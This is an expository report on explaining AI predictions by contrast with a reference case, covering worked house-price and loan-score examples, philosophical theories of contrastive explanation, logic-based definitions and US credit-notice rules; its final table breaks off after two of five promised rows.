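# Explaining AI Predictions by Differences from a Reference Case

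## Explaining a prediction by what differs from a reference case

A difference-based explanation explains an AI system's prediction by stating how the case at hand differs from a reference case, such as a similar house, a typical patient or a treatment the system did not recommend. The more common form is the standalone explanation, which lists the factors or reasons behind one prediction without a comparison. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to their users. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call the standalone form "unilateral" and include among its examples LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that report how much each input pushed a prediction up or down.

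### One house, explained twice

Suppose a system predicts house prices. Each house is a case, and its recorded properties (bathrooms, living area, a grade for build quality) are its attributes. A linear explanation multiplies each attribute's value by a number called its factor, and the result is that attribute's contribution to the price. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), a paper on explaining unusual cases as changes to a base set of factors, uses a factor of $17,000 per bathroom, so two bathrooms contribute $34,000. The example below uses that factor and the paper's factor of $95,000 per thousand square feet; the grade factor, the fixed amount and the two houses are invented.

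| Attribute | Factor | House A | Contribution in A | House B (reference) | A minus B | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $17,000 each | 2 | $34,000 | 2 | 0 | $0 |
| Living area | $95,000 per 1,000 sq ft | 2,000 sq ft | $190,000 | 1,600 sq ft | +400 sq ft | +$38,000 |
| Grade | $30,000 per point | 7 | $210,000 | 8 | −1 | −$30,000 |
| Fixed amount | | | $50,000 | | | $0 |
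| Price | | | $484,000 | $476,000 | | +$8,000 |

The standalone explanation of House A consists of the four amounts in the fourth column, which sum to $484,000. The difference-based explanation starts from House B, which the system prices at $476,000. House A has 400 more square feet, which adds $38,000, and is one grade lower, which subtracts $30,000. The explanation omits bathrooms because both houses have two, and the fixed amount because it is the same for every house. In symbols, with factors *w*, values *x* and a fixed amount *b*, the standalone amounts sum to *b* + Σ*wx*, while the differences sum to Σ*w*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>).

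A standalone list also has a reference, though usually an unstated one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that split a prediction into a sum of contributions, and points out that every such method needs a reference point, explicit or implicit. Common choices are a case with zero for every attribute, the average case, or a sample of cases from the training data. In the table, the unstated reference is a house with no bathrooms, no floor area and a grade of zero, worth $50,000.

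Choices hidden from the reader can greatly change an explanation. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explained the predicted price of a 1,360-square-foot home in King County, Washington. One standard calculation attributed −$97,000 to the living area and another attributed −$316,000. The two calculations differ in how they fill in the attributes they leave out, and neither shows the reader which living area serves as the benchmark. Xu and colleagues then compared the home with a single comparable one. The first home had 430 square feet less, which lowered its predicted price by $27,000, and its traffic noise was two units lower, which raised the prediction by $38,000. An owner could check both differences against the other house.

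### Where the factors come from

Few modern systems price a house by adding up three products, so the factors usually belong to a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. Faithfulness, which many papers call "fidelity", is how closely the explanation reproduces the AI model's predictions. It is separate from accuracy about the world because, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes, a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the model's errors. Bo and colleagues measured both on their house data. Their AI model's predictions differed from the actual sale prices by about $132,500 on average, and their simplest surrogate's predictions differed from the AI model's by about $68,400.

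That simplest surrogate was a global explanation, which applies one set of factors to every case. A local explanation fits its factors only to cases that resemble the one in question. It tends to be more faithful to the model for those cases, and in the same tests its average miss was $32,400, but its factors may not hold elsewhere. For one modest house of 1,500 square feet, the local explanation multiplied the grade by −$7,100, as if better building work made a house cheaper. A reader who applied that factor to other houses would badly misjudge the model. A global surrogate, however, can smooth away distinct patterns in different regions of the data, as *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns. Even a local surrogate can be inaccurate if it is linear, because according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), linear surrogates approximate a complex model poorly where its decisions bend sharply.

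An explanation can be faithful to the model without anyone understanding it. To test understanding, researchers often use forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the AI will output for a given case. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, scored participants on the share of 20 test cases for which they correctly predicted the AI's decision from the explanation, without being shown the decision. When the AI predicts prices, the score is the difference in dollars between the person's estimate and the AI's. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) combines this test with a harder one, counterfactual simulation, in which the person must change an attribute so that the AI's prediction changes.

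### Changed values and changed factors

House A and House B share one set of factors, so the whole gap between them comes from their attribute values. Factors can also differ between houses. Bo and colleagues split their houses at 2,500 square feet and fitted separate factors for each group. An extra 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a house below that size and $215,000 to the price of one at or above it. An extra 400 square feet is worth $38,000 in the smaller group and $86,000 in the larger.

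Many comparisons mix the two. Between a house of 2,000 square feet and one of 3,000, the contribution of living area rises from $190,000 to $645,000, a difference of $455,000. The extra thousand square feet, at the small-house rate, accounts for $95,000. The remaining $360,000 comes from the higher rate, $120,000 more on each of three thousand square feet. With *w* and *x* for the smaller house and *w′* and *x′* for the larger:

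*w′x′* − *wx* = *w*(*x′* − *x*) + (*w′* − *w*)*x′*

One could equally well price the extra space at the large-house rate. The changed value then accounts for $215,000 and the changed factor for $240,000. The total is still $455,000, but the shares depend on which change comes first. The gap between the two prices differs from this total because the other contributions and the fixed amount also change. In the study, the fixed amount was about −$697,000 for typical houses and −$1,660,000 for large ones.

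It matters to readers whether the value or the factor has changed. A changed value is a difference between the houses themselves, which anyone can confirm by measuring them. A changed factor means that the model, or at least its surrogate, treats different sorts of houses differently. A global linear explanation uses the same factors for every house, so it attributes every difference to the attribute values, even when the AI behaves differently in different parts of the market.

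### Three comparisons in use

Property appraisers routinely start from a similar house with a known price and correct for what differs. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, apply this method to AI by adjusting a known example step by step until it matches the new case. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, work with rule-based systems and ask why Alice got a job interview when Bob did not. They also suggest comparing two patients' histories to see why a treatment is possible for only one of them.

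A comparison between groups does not describe individual cases. The two rates for living area, for example, describe small and large houses in general. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use logic to formalize the question of how two groups differ. They find two reasonable ways to answer it, with a full account of the differences or with the smallest single property that tells the groups apart. For example, if exactly two of three statements are true for each member of one group, and exactly one is true for each member of the other, then "at least two are true" holds for every member of the first group and no member of the second. This property is enough to separate the groups, though it does not describe either one completely.

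The remaining comparison is between the option a system chose and one it did not. Buçinca and colleagues studied an AI that recommends physical exercises, and their explanations contrast its recommendation with the exercise a person would probably have picked. Winikoff (2026) does the same in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* for software agents whose programs represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Both options apply to a single case, with the same patient or the same surroundings for the agent, so the explanation has to show how that case favours one option over the other.

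### Contrastive and counterfactual explanation

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing only the differences between the two. The outcome that occurred is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil, terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton's work on why-questions. A counterfactual explanation describes a counterfactual case, a hypothetical version of the real case with some attributes changed, for which the output would be different. Winikoff distinguishes the two by the questions they answer. A contrastive question is about why the system did something, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it did not do. *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* similarly distinguishes explaining why the output is not different from explaining how it could be changed.

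Suppose a lender's system can approve an application, refer it to a clerk or refuse it. A refused applicant asks, "Why refused rather than approved?" The statement "With $2,000 more income, the system would have referred you to a clerk" is a correct counterfactual, but it does not answer the question, because the applicant's foil (the outcome they asked about) was approval. If the system could only approve or refuse, every change that altered the output would also produce the foil. The same list of attributes would then show both what would change the decision and why the applicant was refused rather than approved. Buçinca and colleagues accordingly write that the distinction blurs in tasks with two classes.

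Even then, contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ somewhat in form, because a contrastive one can point to another real applicant while a counterfactual one describes an applicant who does not exist. Buçinca and colleagues observe that people often conflate the two terms. In the logic-based literature that Geibinger and colleagues review, "contrastive explanation" can mean a smallest set of attributes whose change would alter the classification, which is a counterfactual explanation by the definitions above.

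### What the reader gains and what the reader must supply

The most obvious benefit of contrastive explanations may be that they are shorter. One of Winikoff's agents fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why, it gives six reasons: its goal is to get kitchen coffee, it has a card, a colleague's card is available, another colleague with a coffee machine is out, it prefers its own card to a borrowed one, and it prefers kitchen coffee to the coffee shop's. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated agent programs. As full explanations grew beyond about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

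A short explanation is of little use if it keeps the wrong reasons. Contrast can help select the right ones because people tend to ask for an explanation when something differs from what they expected. An explanation that uses their expectation as the reference case can directly address what puzzles them.

All this assumes that the reader knows the reference case. Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), stresses that the person receiving an explanation must understand the case used for comparison. "$8,000 more than House B" means little to someone who has never seen House B. Xu and colleagues concede that unusual cases may also lack a suitable reference.

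The reader also has to do more arithmetic. To reach $484,000 from the differences, they have to start from House B's price, work out each gap, multiply it by its factor and keep track of the signs. One participant in a small study by Bo and colleagues found explanations with added factors logical but "more time-consuming" because of the extra sums.

A list of differences can also hide what both cases share. In the house example, the list leaves out bathrooms because they contribute the same $34,000 to each house, and a reader might conclude that the system ignores them. In the hiring example, Alice's publication is in a journal and Bob's is not, and only Alice has funding. Koopmann and colleagues point out that this contrast makes sense only alongside the fact that both have published, so their definition of a contrastive explanation includes a separate part for common ground. Geibinger and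 colleagues also include such a part. For example, being unable to fly is common ground between a cat and a dog, and it may be needed to distinguish either of them from a crow.

One of Winikoff's results suggests that readers notice when an explanation omits a reason that applies to both cases. In a survey with 104 usable responses, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It omitted that the pancake was ready to turn, which is true either way. Winikoff conjectures that participants had never thought of tossing the pancake, so the explanation answered a question they had not asked.

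## Contrastive explanation in philosophy and social science

A why-question often leaves out the alternative the questioner has in mind, so an explainer can answer the wrong question, as in Winikoff's pancake scenario. Philosophers have studied such mismatches since the 1970s. Some conclude that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q the foil. They also hold that nobody can properly answer the question without knowing Q.

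### One sentence, several questions

*Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

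In Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation, a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than a set of alternatives, often unstated, which he calls the contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" has at least three possible contrast classes. If the alternatives are other things to do with an apple, such as throwing it away, Adam's hunger is a good answer. If they are other fruits, his hunger doesn't explain the choice, because a pear would also have filled him. If they are other people who might have eaten the apple, such as Satan, Adam's hunger explains why he ate it only if Satan was not hungry.

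Sometimes even the context misleads the listener. In a story from *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980), a guest having tea on a terrace sees a shadow approaching and exclaims, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The guest means it as a complaint, but the host takes it as a real question and begins to recount the family's history.

The choice of foil also matters when both parties are serious and well informed. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton describes a famine in India. A local farmer attributes it to the drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to store food. The farmer is explaining why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why it struck India rather than other countries with a drought. Both causes are real, so the two do not contradict each other.

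As Gijsbers points out, no number of examples can prove that every why-question has a foil. Examples do show that a true cause can be a poor answer. An AI system that explains a refused loan can give such an answer, since it usually has to guess whether the applicant is comparing the refusal with an approval, a smaller loan or a neighbour's successful application.

### Contrasts between properties, objects and times

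The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber (2002) sort contrasts by what changes between the fact and the foil. The table applies their categories to House A from the earlier example, which the system priced at $484,000. The $450,000 and $470,000 prices are invented.

| What changes | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The property | Why does this object have property P rather than Q? | Why did the system price House A at $484,000 rather than $450,000? |
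| The object | Why does this object have P, while that one has Q? | Why did it price House A at $484,000 and House B at $476,000? |
| The time | Why does this object have P now, when it had Q before? | Why did it price House A at $484,000 this month and $470,000 last month? |

Explaining one case by comparing it with another is a contrast between objects. Both houses exist and the system has priced both, so a reader can look up every attribute of each. In a contrast between properties, the foil never happened, so someone has to construct a $450,000 version of House A. A contrast between times also uses two real records, but the developers may have retrained the model in between, so the predicted price may have changed because of the system rather than the house.

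Contrasts between objects also differ in that the fact and the foil can both be true. House A cannot have two predicted prices at once, but House B can have any predicted price regardless of House A's. Philosophers call such a fact and foil compatible. Lipton made compatible contrasts the main test of his analysis, while Gijsbers leaves them out of his because he considers them too unlike the others.

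### Lipton's difference condition

In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton holds that explaining an event means giving its causes, and he lists several advantages of this view. People can know the cause of an event without knowing what caused the cause, so an explanation doesn't have to trace every earlier cause. The view also gives explanation a direction, from cause to effect. A star's speed of recession explains the red shift in its light, not the reverse, even though astronomers use the shift as evidence for the speed.

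Any event has many causes, so explaining it requires selecting among them. Lipton's criterion is the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

His standard example concerns two men, Smith and Jones. Smith contracted paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. Here P is Smith's paresis, Q is Jones's paresis, and the history of not-Q is the medical history of a man who stayed free of the disease. The condition applies in three steps:

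1. Find a cause of P. Smith had untreated syphilis.
2. Work out what the corresponding event would be for the other man. It would be untreated syphilis in Jones.
3. Look for that event in Jones's history. If Jones never had syphilis, then Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones became ill. If Jones had it too, then Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it does not explain the contrast.

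Lipton defends the condition against two rival accounts. On one, which he associates with Dennis Temple, an explainer first explains the fact and then observes that it ruled out the foil. This account fails for Smith and Jones because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from becoming ill.

Lewis gives the other rival account in *Causal Explanation*. On this account, a contrastive explanation cites something in the causal history of the fact that would not have been in the history of the alternative, had the alternative occurred. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have been a reason to visit Oxford, so it does not explain the choice.

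Lipton replies by supposing that Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. It would correctly fail the difference condition, because Oxford's invitation corresponds to it.

The same objection applies to the two houses. House A's two bathrooms contribute to its price but not to House B's. By Lewis's test, they would therefore help to explain why the prices differ, as would everything else on House A's standalone list. Lipton's condition excludes the bathrooms because House B also has two.

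### Where the condition needs help

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. One gap is that it leaves unclear what counts as "corresponding". Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, and Lipton has no general rule for telling relevant absences from irrelevant ones. In *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, Lavelle and Botterill address the related question of why only a few of the countless things that did not happen serve as explanations. They solve this by slightly amending Lipton's condition. In the housing market, the lack of a garage can explain why one house costs less than another that has one, but the lack of a moat cannot explain the difference because neither house has a moat.

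For tabular data, correspondence is easy to establish, because one house's living area corresponds to the other's. But both houses have a living area, so applying the condition requires reading "no corresponding event" as "a different value".

Real cases also tend to differ in several ways, and Lipton does not say what an explanation should then include, especially when the differences have opposite effects. For example, House A's extra space raises its price relative to House B's, while its lower grade reduces it. A linear explanation can compare these two effects in dollars, but the difference condition provides no way to do so.

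Lipton's condition is also hard to apply unless both cases actually occurred. In his thermometer example, the mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer at which the temperature stayed the same. Explanations of why an AI chose one option over another have the same problem, since the rejected option has no causal history. Lewis's test fits them more naturally because it uses a hypothetical alternative.

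When the condition is applied to an AI prediction, the event to explain is the prediction itself. The attributes cause the prediction because the model computes it from them, but they need not cause anything in the housing market. If the factors come from a surrogate model, they may not even reflect how the AI model arrived at its price.

### What a second case contributes

According to Lipton, someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones became ill often wants to know only what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so Jones serves as a substitute for the healthy Smith. In John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which Lipton takes as his model, an investigator likewise looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where the effect occurred with a similar case where it did not, to see how they differ.

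Without a foil, the question about Smith is very vague, because he might have stayed well in many different ways. Lipton thinks a foil reduces the vagueness in two ways, which he calls focusing and fixing. Focusing narrows the alternative. It is hard to say what would have been different if the runner Johnson had lost a race, since he could have lost in countless ways, but it is easier if the loss was to Christie. Fixing holds constant whatever the two cases share. Comparing India with other countries in drought holds the drought constant and lets the food reserves vary, while comparing this year with earlier years does the reverse. The questioner does not need to know what the shared conditions are.

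Contrastive explanation is most clearly useful when someone wants to fix a fault. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes of the car's normal running, so an owner who removed one of them might stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead the owner to the fault.

Anyone with access to an AI model can change an input attribute, run the model again and see what it would have predicted, which is not possible with a patient or a famine. This makes the comparison that Lipton thought impossible for Smith easy for House A. A real second house is therefore less necessary as evidence, but it can still help a reader by determining which attributes to vary, by how much, and which to hold constant.

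### What people ask for

Tim Miller brought these ideas to the attention of AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 social science publications and focuses on everyday explanations of particular events. The first of its four main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not simply why P happened. The others are that people select one or two causes and do not expect a complete list, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that explanation is social, so explainers adapt it to what the other person seems to believe.

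Miller claims that the foil shows what the questioner expected, and so reveals a gap in their understanding. Miller also claims that a contrastive explanation takes less mental effort for both the questioner and the explainer, because the explainer can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share.

Miller supports these claims with different kinds of evidence. For the link between foils and expectations, he cites the psychologist Denis Hilton, who analyses explanation as a form of conversation, and research by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon on how contrasts guide people who learn categories by explaining them. For the claim about effort, he cites philosophical arguments by Lewis, Lipton and Petri Ylikoski. These arguments make it plausible that a shorter answer is easier to give and to follow, but they don't measure effort.

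A preference for contrastive questions does not show that contrastive answers improve understanding. A homeowner might ask why a system priced House A higher than House B, be satisfied with the answer, and still be unable to predict the system's price for a third house. Researchers need a test such as forward simulation to find out whether the answer helped.

According to Lewis, an explanation can disappoint because its information is false, too scanty, already known to the listener, or of the wrong sort, because there is too much of it, or because it leaves an earlier mistake uncorrected. A well-chosen foil helps with information that is of the wrong sort or excessive. It does not make the explanation true, and it may highlight a difference the reader has already noticed.

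### Definitions a computer can use

A program cannot apply Lipton's condition without exact definitions of "cause", "corresponding" and "difference". Miller defined these terms using structural causal models, which describe a system as a set of variables and equations that determine each variable from others. In his account, an explanation is a pair of values for the same variables, where one value helped to cause the fact and the other is a cause of the foil. For the two houses, one such pair is living areas of 2,000 and 1,600 square feet. A cause therefore corresponds to the same variable with a different value.

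Miller defines contrastive explanation separately for a hypothetical alternative and for a second actual case. When the alternative is hypothetical, the explainer has to find a change to the real situation under which the alternative would have occurred. With a second actual case, both situations are given and the explainer compares their causes.

Geibinger and colleagues, whose work Lipton partly inspired, use logic instead of causal models. Their basic definition starts from descriptions of two cases, *S* and *S′*. The first has property φ and lacks ψ, and the second has ψ and lacks φ. An explanation consists of three statements:

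- θ, which is true of the first case,
- θ′, which is true of the second case,
- χ, which is true of both.

Together, θ and χ must guarantee that a case has φ and lacks ψ, while θ′ and χ must guarantee ψ without φ. The definition selects the triple with the fewest basic statements among those that meet both conditions. If several are equally short, it selects the one with the longest shared part χ.

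In an invented example, a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, savings and a guarantor. Anna has a job and savings but no guarantor, and the lender approves her. Ben has only a job, and the lender refuses him. Each decision takes two facts to guarantee. Anna's approval follows from her having a job and savings, and Ben's refusal follows from his having neither savings nor a guarantor.

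| Explanation | Anna's part (θ) | Ben's part (θ′) | Shared part (χ) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate reasons | job, savings | no savings, no guarantor | none | 4 |
| Reasons with a shared part | savings | no savings | job, no guarantor | 4 |

Both explanations have a length of four, so we prefer the one with the longer shared part. That explanation is that the lender approved Anna and refused Ben because she has savings and he does not, given that both have jobs and neither has a guarantor. Separate reasons for the two decisions would be equally true, but they would suggest that Anna's job set her apart from Ben. The shared part also keeps the reader from wrongly concluding that savings alone secure approval, or that an applicant with a job and a guarantor would need them.

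### Smallest change or shortest reasons

When there is no second case, Geibinger and colleagues offer two definitions, which can give different answers. In their example, one classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another labels it a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. The question is why a large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is a pelican and not a seagull.

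Under one definition, the explanation is the smallest change to the bird. It would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. Under the other, the explanation is the shortest pair of reasons, which adds a grey wing to those two changes. The grey wing is unnecessary, because with the other changes made, the bird's white body and webbed feet would be enough to make it a seagull. It is included because "grey wing" is a shorter reason than "white body and webbed feet". The smallest change is more useful to people who want to know how to change an outcome.

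Geibinger and colleagues also applied their definitions to decision trees trained on real data, including measurements of iris flowers. In one case, under both definitions, the tree classified a flower as versicolor rather than virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. They write that a longer petal would have changed the species. This misreads their formulas, under which a flower that differed only in having longer petals would still be versicolor.

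### Comparing two individuals in a knowledge base

Koopmann and colleagues define contrastive explanations as answers to the question "Why is *a* an instance of C, but *b* is not?" Their definition applies to knowledge bases, which contain facts about individuals and general rules for drawing conclusions from those facts. In their hiring example, anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview, and a person qualifies by having funding or leading a group. Alice gets an interview and Bob does not.

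An explanation in this system is a pattern with blanks, such as "*x* published at *y*, *y* is a journal, and *x* has funding from *z*". For Alice, the known facts fill every blank. For Bob, they support only the first statement, so that statement is what he and Alice have in common, and the other two are the difference between them. If those two were also true of Bob, he would get an interview. The knowledge base contains no funder for Bob, so the program fills that blank with an invented name.

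Some differences cannot be removed without contradicting what is already known. Alice also leads a research group, so another explanation might be that Bob would get an interview if his publication were in a journal and he led the group. But Bob is a postdoc, and the rules forbid postdocs from leading groups. Koopmann and colleagues keep such explanations and list the facts they conflict with. This is more informative than proposing an impossible change without comment, and discarding these explanations would sometimes leave none.

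An explanation can also depend on whether the program may use conclusions as well as recorded facts. Suppose that qualified nominees receive a job offer and that all professors are qualified. The records list Alice as a professor and a nominee, and Bob only as qualified. Using only recorded facts, the program's explanation is that Alice is a professor and a nominee, which suggests that Bob should have become a professor. If the program can also use the conclusion that Alice is qualified, it can explain Bob's lack of an offer more accurately: both are qualified, but only Alice is a nominee.

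### How hard the best explanation is to find

Koopmann and colleagues consider three goals: a small difference, few conflicts and a large common ground. An explanation that does better on one goal can do worse on another. In the hiring example, the explanation based on funding avoids conflicts, while the one based on group leadership identifies more that Alice and Bob have in common.

How much computation an explanation takes depends heavily on the goal. In a simple logic, a program can quickly check that no other explanation has a difference made up of only some of the same statements. Checking that no other explanation has fewer statements in its difference is much harder, because the program has to rule out every alternative, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. The same is true of finding the common ground with the most statements. Avoiding conflicts is harder still, because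 the program may need to invent new individuals, like Bob's unnamed funder, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In richer logics, all of these checks can take exponential time or worse.

Explanations that fit the definitions of Geibinger and colleagues also take a lot of computation to find. A program has to search for a short explanation and check that each candidate holds in every possible situation. Geibinger and colleagues think a fast general method is unlikely.

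Typical problems are easier than the worst ones. Koopmann and colleagues tested their method for finding small differences on randomly generated questions about existing knowledge bases. It answered about 70% of them within the limit of ten minutes per question. The differences it found contained fewer than two statements on average. Answers took an average of 3 seconds in the simple logic and 9 seconds in the richer one, although a few took more than 6 minutes. Conflicts never arose in the simple logic and were uncommon in the richer one. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people who read them.

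### Is every explanation contrastive?

Many philosophers deny that contrast is fundamental and try to show that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" is an ordinary explanation of P with something added. Temple and John Carroll hold that the answer explains both P and why Q did not happen. David-Hillel Ruben holds that it explains P and shows how P prevented Q or was otherwise relevant to it.

Lewis reaches a similar position from his view that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash can include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Every explanation is therefore partial, and people need ways to indicate which part they want, such as adding "rather than Q" or "in economic terms" to the question. On this view, a contrast is a useful way to phrase a request, but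 it does not require a special kind of explanation.

Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. He imagines going to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also showing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it does not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. A contrastive explanation therefore need not contain an explanation of the plain fact.

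Carroll answers that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, because a preference only ranks options against each other. If voters disliked Clinton less than Trump, that explains why they chose her over him, but not why they voted for her, since there were other candidates. Similarly, an AI system's reason for ranking one treatment above another does not show that either treatment is good.

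Christopher Hitchcock avoids the problem by proposing that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two happened. If Lipton was going to see one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain which one he saw. This analysis keeps ordinary explanation as the basic notion and accounts for why the contrastive question is easier to answer.

Some philosophers deny that every explanation needs a foil. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that a person can ask why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it did not burn red. A defender of foils can reply that the question contrasts green with every other colour. If the questioner rejects that contrast too, the only foil left is that the event did not happen, and the question becomes "why P rather than not P". Ruben dismisses this wording as a "tedious pleonasm" for "why P".

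Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides. He argues that a complete answer to an unrestricted "why P?" would include everything that made a difference to P, and that each contrastive explanation is part of this answer, which nobody can ever give in full. A set of causes that guarantees the event is not enough. Suppose someone sees a colleague, Peter, fall past a third-floor window. Peter was outside the fifth floor a second earlier, which together with the laws of motion guarantees that he would pass the window. Learning this leaves the onlooker as puzzled as before, because they want to know why Peter is falling rather than safely indoors. Since both sides can accept this account, Gijsbers concludes that they disagree only about what should count as an explanation.

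His argument covers only foils that are incompatible with the fact, so it does not directly apply to comparisons between two cases. In a linear model, however, the idea of a fragment is easy to check. A reader with the full lists of contributions for both houses can subtract one from the other to find every difference, but the differences alone are not enough to reconstruct either list.

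## Choosing the reference case

One prediction can have several correct difference-based explanations, because each reference case gives a different one. A lender might tell a refused applicant that the main reason was her income, her card debt or her late payments, depending on whom the lender compared her with.

### One applicant, three references

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 points. Everyone starts with 640. The lender adds 2 points for each $1,000 of income and 5 for each year of credit history. It subtracts 2 points for each percent of the card limit in use and 30 for each recent late payment. Maria scores 560, so the lender refuses her.

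| Attribute | Maria | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | One similar approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $70,000 | $42,000 | $40,000 |
| Card limit in use | 60% | 45% | 40% | 65% |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 560 | 705 | 605 | 605 |

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains a refusal by dividing the gap between the refused applicant's score and the score of an approved reference among the input features. For a linear score, the calculation is the same as for the two houses, with points instead of dollars.

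| Attribute | Against all applicants | Against those who just passed | Against the similar applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −60 | −4 | 0 |
| Card limit in use | −30 | −40 | +10 |
| Late payments | −30 | −6 | −60 |
| Years of credit history | −25 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | −145 | −45 | −45 |

The leading reason is income when Maria is compared with the average applicant, card use when she is compared with those who just passed, and late payments when she is compared with the similar applicant. Her record and the lender's factors are the same in every column. The size of the score gap doesn't explain the change either, because two of the references both score 605 but give different leading reasons. Card use counts in Maria's favour against the similar applicant, who uses more of the limit than she does.

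In real data the effect can be smaller. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explains why a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club rejected a high-income borrower, whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the risk, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio added almost nothing. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applications, recently opened accounts still added the most, 0.11, but the other three attributes each added 0.02 or 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that those three did not matter.

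### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

American lenders routinely choose a reference case. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or disclose the right to request them. Regulation B implements the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the regulation in the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. The CFPB uses the word "factor" for what this report calls an attribute.

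The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons behind a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can look for the attributes on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

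Maria's lender could therefore list either card use or income first. A real score may use dozens of attributes, but the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of average can therefore also determine which attributes the notice mentions.

The applicant may never learn which comparison the lender made. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why an attribute counted against someone. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Maria's notice could list just "income", which looks like a standalone explanation but depends on a comparison with the average applicant.

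This wording is still in the commentary as amended effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but its July examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), describe changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programs, not to the rules on notices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued on October 29 over the rollback of three protections in the regulation. The CFPB also withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, one of them about complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary remains the official interpretation, and following it in good faith protects a lender from civil liability under the act.

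### Five kinds of reference case

The table lists five possible reference cases, including a group average, with the question each one helps answer and the data an explainer needs to use it.

| Reference case | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The most similar real case | Why did the system treat these two differently? | Records of other cases and a measure of similarity |
| The nearest case with a different outcome | What is the least that would have changed the outcome? | The model, or records with their outcomes, and a measure of distance |
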